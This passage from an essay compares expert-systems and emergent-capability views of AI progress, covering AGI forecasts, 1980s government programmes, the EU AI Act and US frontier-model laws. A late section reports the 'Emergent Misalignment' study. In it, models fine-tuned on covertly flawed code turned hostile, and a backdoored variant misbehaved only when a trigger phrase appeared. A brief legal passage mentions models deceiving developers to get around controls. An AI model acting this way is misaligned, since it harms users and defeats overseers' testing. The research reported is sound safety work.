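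Those medians leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The overall probability of AGI reaches 50% when the probability that assumes arrival this century reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That would happen around 2057, about halfway between the expert dates of 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to score, and they underestimated the pace of progress. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. It had already passed three hours when the survey closed. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected that in 2028. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a model that can complete a 40-hour week of work half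 the time has already reached eight hours at 80% success.

The panel underestimated progress on METR's software tasks, and some of the same reasoning may have led it to expect AGI too late, so these results are a reason to put more weight on earlier dates. They don't prove that the panel's AGI forecast is too late, because the definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, including much work that no program can score.

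### What each view leads people to expect

Specific predictions are easier to compare than dates.

| Question | Expert-systems view | Emergent-capability view |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Systems are strong where experts have contributed and weak elsewhere | Many fields improve together, including some that nobody worked on |
| Speed | Depends on how fast people can supply knowledge | Depends on compute, data and better learning methods |
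| Surprise | Mostly small, since builders choose what to add | Common, since builders find out by testing |
| Limit | Near the best that experts can explain or demonstrate | Beyond human knowledge wherever a system can test its own ideas |

The last row is the most useful to watch. If people supply the knowledge, progress should slow as models approach the best practitioners in a field, because nobody is left to teach them more. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture shows that this limit does not hold in mathematics. But mathematics has proof checkers, so the result is weak evidence about fields like management, where a bad decision may take years to show and nobody can rerun the year with a different one. If progress slows near expert level in such fields but continues in mathematics and programming, that would suggest the limit comes from a shortage of reliable feedback. If it slows in both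 groups of fields, that would fit the expert-systems view better.

It is harder to measure whether a new ability surprised people, because they seldom record in advance which abilities they do not expect. Forecasts for single abilities are also unreliable, even when a test exists. The forecasting errors of 2026 don't show whether the abilities themselves were surprising, since someone could predict exactly what models will learn to do and still be wrong about when.

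### Why neither view fixes a date

The expert-systems view implies that progress takes human work, but not that it must be slow, because companies can buy more of that work. People often assume that the view implies slow progress because Cyc and the fractional-progress surveys made it look slow. If AI has to learn 1,000 occupations separately, a company that covers ten a month needs more than eight years, while one that covers 100 a month needs ten months. Patel drew a pessimistic conclusion from the laboratories' spending on expert-built tasks, but enough of that spending could also speed up progress.

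The emergent-capability view also doesn't give a date for AGI by itself, although it is associated with short timelines. A forecaster has to estimate how much more compute an ability needs and how fast compute will grow. If the ability needs 1,000 times as much compute and growth is fourfold a year, the wait is five years. If growth slows to 1.5 times a year because chips, electricity or investors' money run short, the wait is 17 years. If the ability needs 10^10 times as much, even fourfold growth takes almost 17 years. Someone who thinks AI progress comes almost entirely from scale can therefore expect AGI later than someone who thinks people will have to teach AI every job.

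## How each view shapes regulation and safety policy

Governments have to choose policies before anyone knows which view is right. In the 1980s Japan and the United States spent heavily on research that followed the expert-systems view. Recent laws on the most powerful models draw more on the emergent-capability view, because they allow for abilities that developers may discover only by testing a model.

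### Public money in the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to create a new kind of computer for reasoning. An institute, ICOT, did the research. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost over ten years at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million.

According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the project assumed that logical inference from knowledge bases would be the core function of future computers. Suppose such a computer stores the facts that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that a patient is allergic to penicillins, and a rule against giving people drugs from a group they are allergic to. It can infer that this patient shouldn't have amoxicillin, even though nobody entered that conclusion. ICOT built hardware and a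 programming language to make many such inferences at once.

By 1992 ICOT had machines with about 1,000 processors in total, and they solved some problems dozens or hundreds of times as fast as a single processor. It also had prototype programs for tasks such as legal reasoning. But the computer industry had gone in other directions. A New York Times report from that June, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, found that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering the software to anyone who wanted it. The report also credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

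Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle implies that ICOT was working on the less important problem, because faster inference doesn't help extract knowledge from experts. The project's disappointing end is therefore better evidence about specialized logic hardware than about the value of expert knowledge.

The United States responded partly with the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for the programme, estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It proposed three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage naval battles.

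DARPA liked expert systems partly because people could inspect and change their rules. It contrasted these systems, which could explain their reasoning, with "black boxes" that users couldn't examine. Its plan also described a computer-controlled radar that had recently faced aircraft that approached in groups of four, then split up in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to write a fix and get it to the front. DARPA expected a knowledge base to be much quicker to change.

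*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts the programme's total spending at just over $1 billion by 1993. It concludes that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Expert systems and computer vision had looked the most promising but were the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their goals, at a time when speech researchers were turning from hand-written rules to statistics.

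Some expert systems did succeed at single jobs, especially in planning. A logistics program called DART is said to have contributed enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme spent on AI. But researchers couldn't build a single shell that would work for every task. The programme was not a clean test of the expert-systems view, because it also suffered budget cuts and went through at least eight management schemes in ten years.

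Together the two programmes cost about $1.4 billion over a decade. Senator cites an estimate that companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024 alone. Even allowing for inflation, public research funding at 1980s levels would have much less influence today. Governments now affect AI more through law, and lawmakers have to define what each law covers.

### What European law counts as AI

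The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper with comments from member states, quotes the proposal, which defined an AI system as software that uses a listed technique and can generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people set. The list, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (including expert systems), and statistical approaches with search and optimisation. Under this definition, both MYCIN and the Kraków network would have been AI systems.

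A spreadsheet that fitted a trend line to last year's sales and predicted next month's might have counted as AI under the definition in the European Commission's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted concerns that the definition was too broad and might contain loopholes.

The version adopted in 2024 dropped the list. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, an explanatory passage, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". On a plain reading, that would exclude MYCIN, since people wrote all its rules. But the same recital includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that make inference possible.

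The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) try to resolve this with examples.

| Program | Status under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | AI system |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | AI system |
| Database search for customers who bought a product last month | Outside the definition |
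| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with hand-written rules | Outside the definition |
| Forecast of tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | Outside the definition |

One can explain the second and third rows. A diagnostic expert system chains rules together to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down for that patient, while the database search carries out one operation exactly as specified. By that reasoning, tax software probably falls outside, because the law fixes each step. The chess program is harder to explain because it also works out moves that nobody wrote down, and it has the same basic design as Deep Blue. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's criticism of an earlier draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples.

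The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the definition unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The Commission expects the vast majority of systems that count as AI to face no requirements under the Act. The heavier duties apply to particular uses, such as hiring people, grading exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits. A provider has to state a system's intended purpose, and regulators judge the risk from that. This works well for an expert system or a narrow learned one like the Kraków network, because its builders know what it is for, but less well for a language model that can help with a tax return, a poem or a cyberattack.

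### Separate duties for general-purpose models

Lawmakers therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the 2021 proposal. Every provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

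A model can be placed in the systemic-risk group because of its "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes it has if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. A graphics card performing 10^14 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much computation, so a developer is unlikely to reach the threshold by accident. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' reasoning that companies have to plan and reserve this much computing power in advance. A provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

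The threshold can misclassify models in both directions. A provider may try to show that a model above it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission may also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also change the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* recommends adding benchmarks that measure capability directly.

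The threshold is still 10^25. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The same summer, the EU postponed duties for many high-risk uses, including employment, education and credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written when the delay was still a proposal, noted that the delay would not directly affect enforcement against general-purpose models. For now, the EU is enforcing its rules for powerful models before many of its rules for high-risk uses, although the Act began almost entirely as a law about uses.

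### From unexpected abilities to state laws

Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave the main argument for regulating powerful models directly in "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, that it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm, and that models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. They proposed that developers assess each model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, and keep checking for new abilities afterwards. They also wanted governments to set standards and require developers to register and report, and they discussed licensing. They suggested that one simple way to choose which models to regulate would be to cover those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

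This argument relies on the emergent-capability view's claim that people learn what a system can do by testing it. It doesn't depend on whether abilities appear suddenly, because an ability that improved smoothly could still surprise a developer who never measured it.

Testing after release also makes sense because a model can become more capable without any increase in pretraining compute. Users may find better ways to prompt it, or someone may bring out an ability by training the model on a few hundred examples, as Snell and colleagues did. A model that was harmless at release could therefore be dangerous months later.

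Several US states have enacted parts of this proposal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a new model. They don't need a licence, and the law sets no pass mark for the assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody would program a model to do this on purpose, so lawmakers were clearly preparing for models that behave in ways their developers did not intend.

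New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for reports, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

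The compute thresholds differ enough that a model can exceed Europe's but not California's. Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold but well under half of California's.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker argued in "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy" (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better methods and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Patel's small experiments suggested that this efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.57 a year. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 FLOP to reach when the AI Act passed in 2024 would take only about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below the Act's threshold. Training compute also leaves out the extra computation that many models now use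 while answering a question.

Small models can also do serious harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and a risk-scoring model had helped choose which families to check. The danger came from how officials used the scores, and training such a model takes only a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in "Training Compute Thresholds" (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude measure, but recommended it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. The closer look would then determine what precautions the developer has to take.

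This is a good argument for using a threshold to choose which models to test, but a poor one for letting it decide everything. The European version comes closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add smaller models. But a threshold that misses dangerous models is useful only if someone is looking for them in other ways. As training becomes more efficient, regulators will have to rely more on measured abilities or lower the threshold, which would then cover many harmless models.

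### Regulating uses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Unlike proponents of the expert-systems view, they accept that learning methods are general, but they doubt that progress in those methods leads quickly to power in the world.

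Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the information it would need to prevent harm. A request for a persuasive email to a company's staff, for example, could be for marketing or for phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving away passwords. The text might be identical in both cases, so the model can't distinguish them. The company's email filter can check the sender and the links, so they would put more of the defence there. Similarly, a hospital regulator can judge a diagnostic tool by patient outcomes, whatever method its developers used.

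Supporters of model-level rules can answer that regulators can't write rules for uses they haven't thought of. Fraudsters also won't follow rules for email senders, although a good filter works without their cooperation. Some risks also arise before a model has outside users. A company might use a new model for its own research for months before releasing it, when no customer or hospital regulator would see what it does.

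Use-based rules are stronger when an identifiable organisation makes a decision about someone, such as refusing a loan, because the organisation knows the purpose and the person affected can complain. Model-level duties are more useful when one ability could help with many kinds of harm and the people misusing it are hard to find. Filters can stop a lot of phishing, but there may be no equivalent defence against someone who uses a model to help make a pathogen. The two kinds of rule are compatible, and the AI Act has both.

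### Inspecting rules and measuring behaviour

Each view also suggests how to make a system safe. People can inspect and correct the rules in an expert system such as MYCIN. Developers of a learned model, which is closer to something "grown" than built, mostly measure its behaviour and then try to find out what inside the network caused it.

Reading rules works less well in a large system. XCON's 6,200 rules formed about 19 million pairs, and any pair might interact unexpectedly. An inspector can also approve every rule without noticing that one is missing. MYCIN's builders tested its prescriptions as well as inspecting its rules. Both kinds of system therefore need testing, but an expert system has the advantage that a correction usually affects only a known part of it.

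A 2025 experiment showed that this can be far from true of a learned model. In "Emergent Misalignment", Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. "Emergent" here means that nobody trained the model to behave this way. Other researchers later produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so it can occur in small models too.

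Betley and colleagues compared this model with two others. One was trained on secure code and stayed well behaved. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but in its examples the user had asked for flaws for a computer security class. It didn't become hostile either, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The original model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant secretly harming a user.

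In MYCIN, by contrast, someone could add 6,000 bad rules about computer code without changing the system's advice on meningitis, because no rule about meningitis refers to code. A neural network uses the same parameters for many abilities, which helps explain why training in one field can improve or damage its performance in another.

Testing does not always reveal such a change. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote flawed code and was hostile on other subjects only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

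Looking inside the model may help. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters became more active in models like these, and that adjusting it could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were studying a problem that Betley's team had already discovered by asking the models questions.

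The experiment also shows a gap in compute thresholds. If the 6,000 examples contain 3 million tokens and the original model was trained on 15 trillion, fine-tuning adds one part in five million to the training compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. A company that fine-tunes a model for a narrow task should therefore test it on unrelated subjects, whether or not the law requires it.

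Unexpected behaviour can still be someone's fault. Kim argues that law should focus on the people whose choices lead to an outcome, even when they are numerous and far removed from it, and should not look for an agent emerging inside the machine. Her argument fits this case well because whoever chose the 6,000 examples could have tested the result, even though nobody chose the hostile answers.

### Policies that make sense under both views

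Incident reporting is useful however a system gets its abilities. A missing rule and a badly trained network can both harm a patient, and other hospitals need to know when that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of the case for model-level regulation, but they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection as policies that would help whatever happens with AI. California's law includes both policies.

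Organisations should also test a complete system where they plan to use it. A hospital could run a diagnostic program on its own past cases, whether the program resembles DXplain or a language model. It could also record which version gave each piece of advice, so that if an update made the advice worse, staff could find the affected patients and go back to the earlier version.

A less familiar policy would have AI companies tell regulators which fields they buy expert-built tasks in. If expert help largely determines what models can do, a company that buys thousands of virology tasks will probably get a model that is good at virology, so the purchases would give regulators an early warning. If abilities also transfer widely between fields, these reports would miss some abilities and regulators would still need tests, but reporting would cost companies little.

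All this takes people who understand the technology. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The two views lead to different conclusions about where AI specialists should work. If AI advances one field at a time, medical, financial and transport regulators can each hire specialists and keep up with their own field. If one new model can improve in all those fields at once, a central body can more efficiently test the model and warn the other regulators before it reaches their fields.
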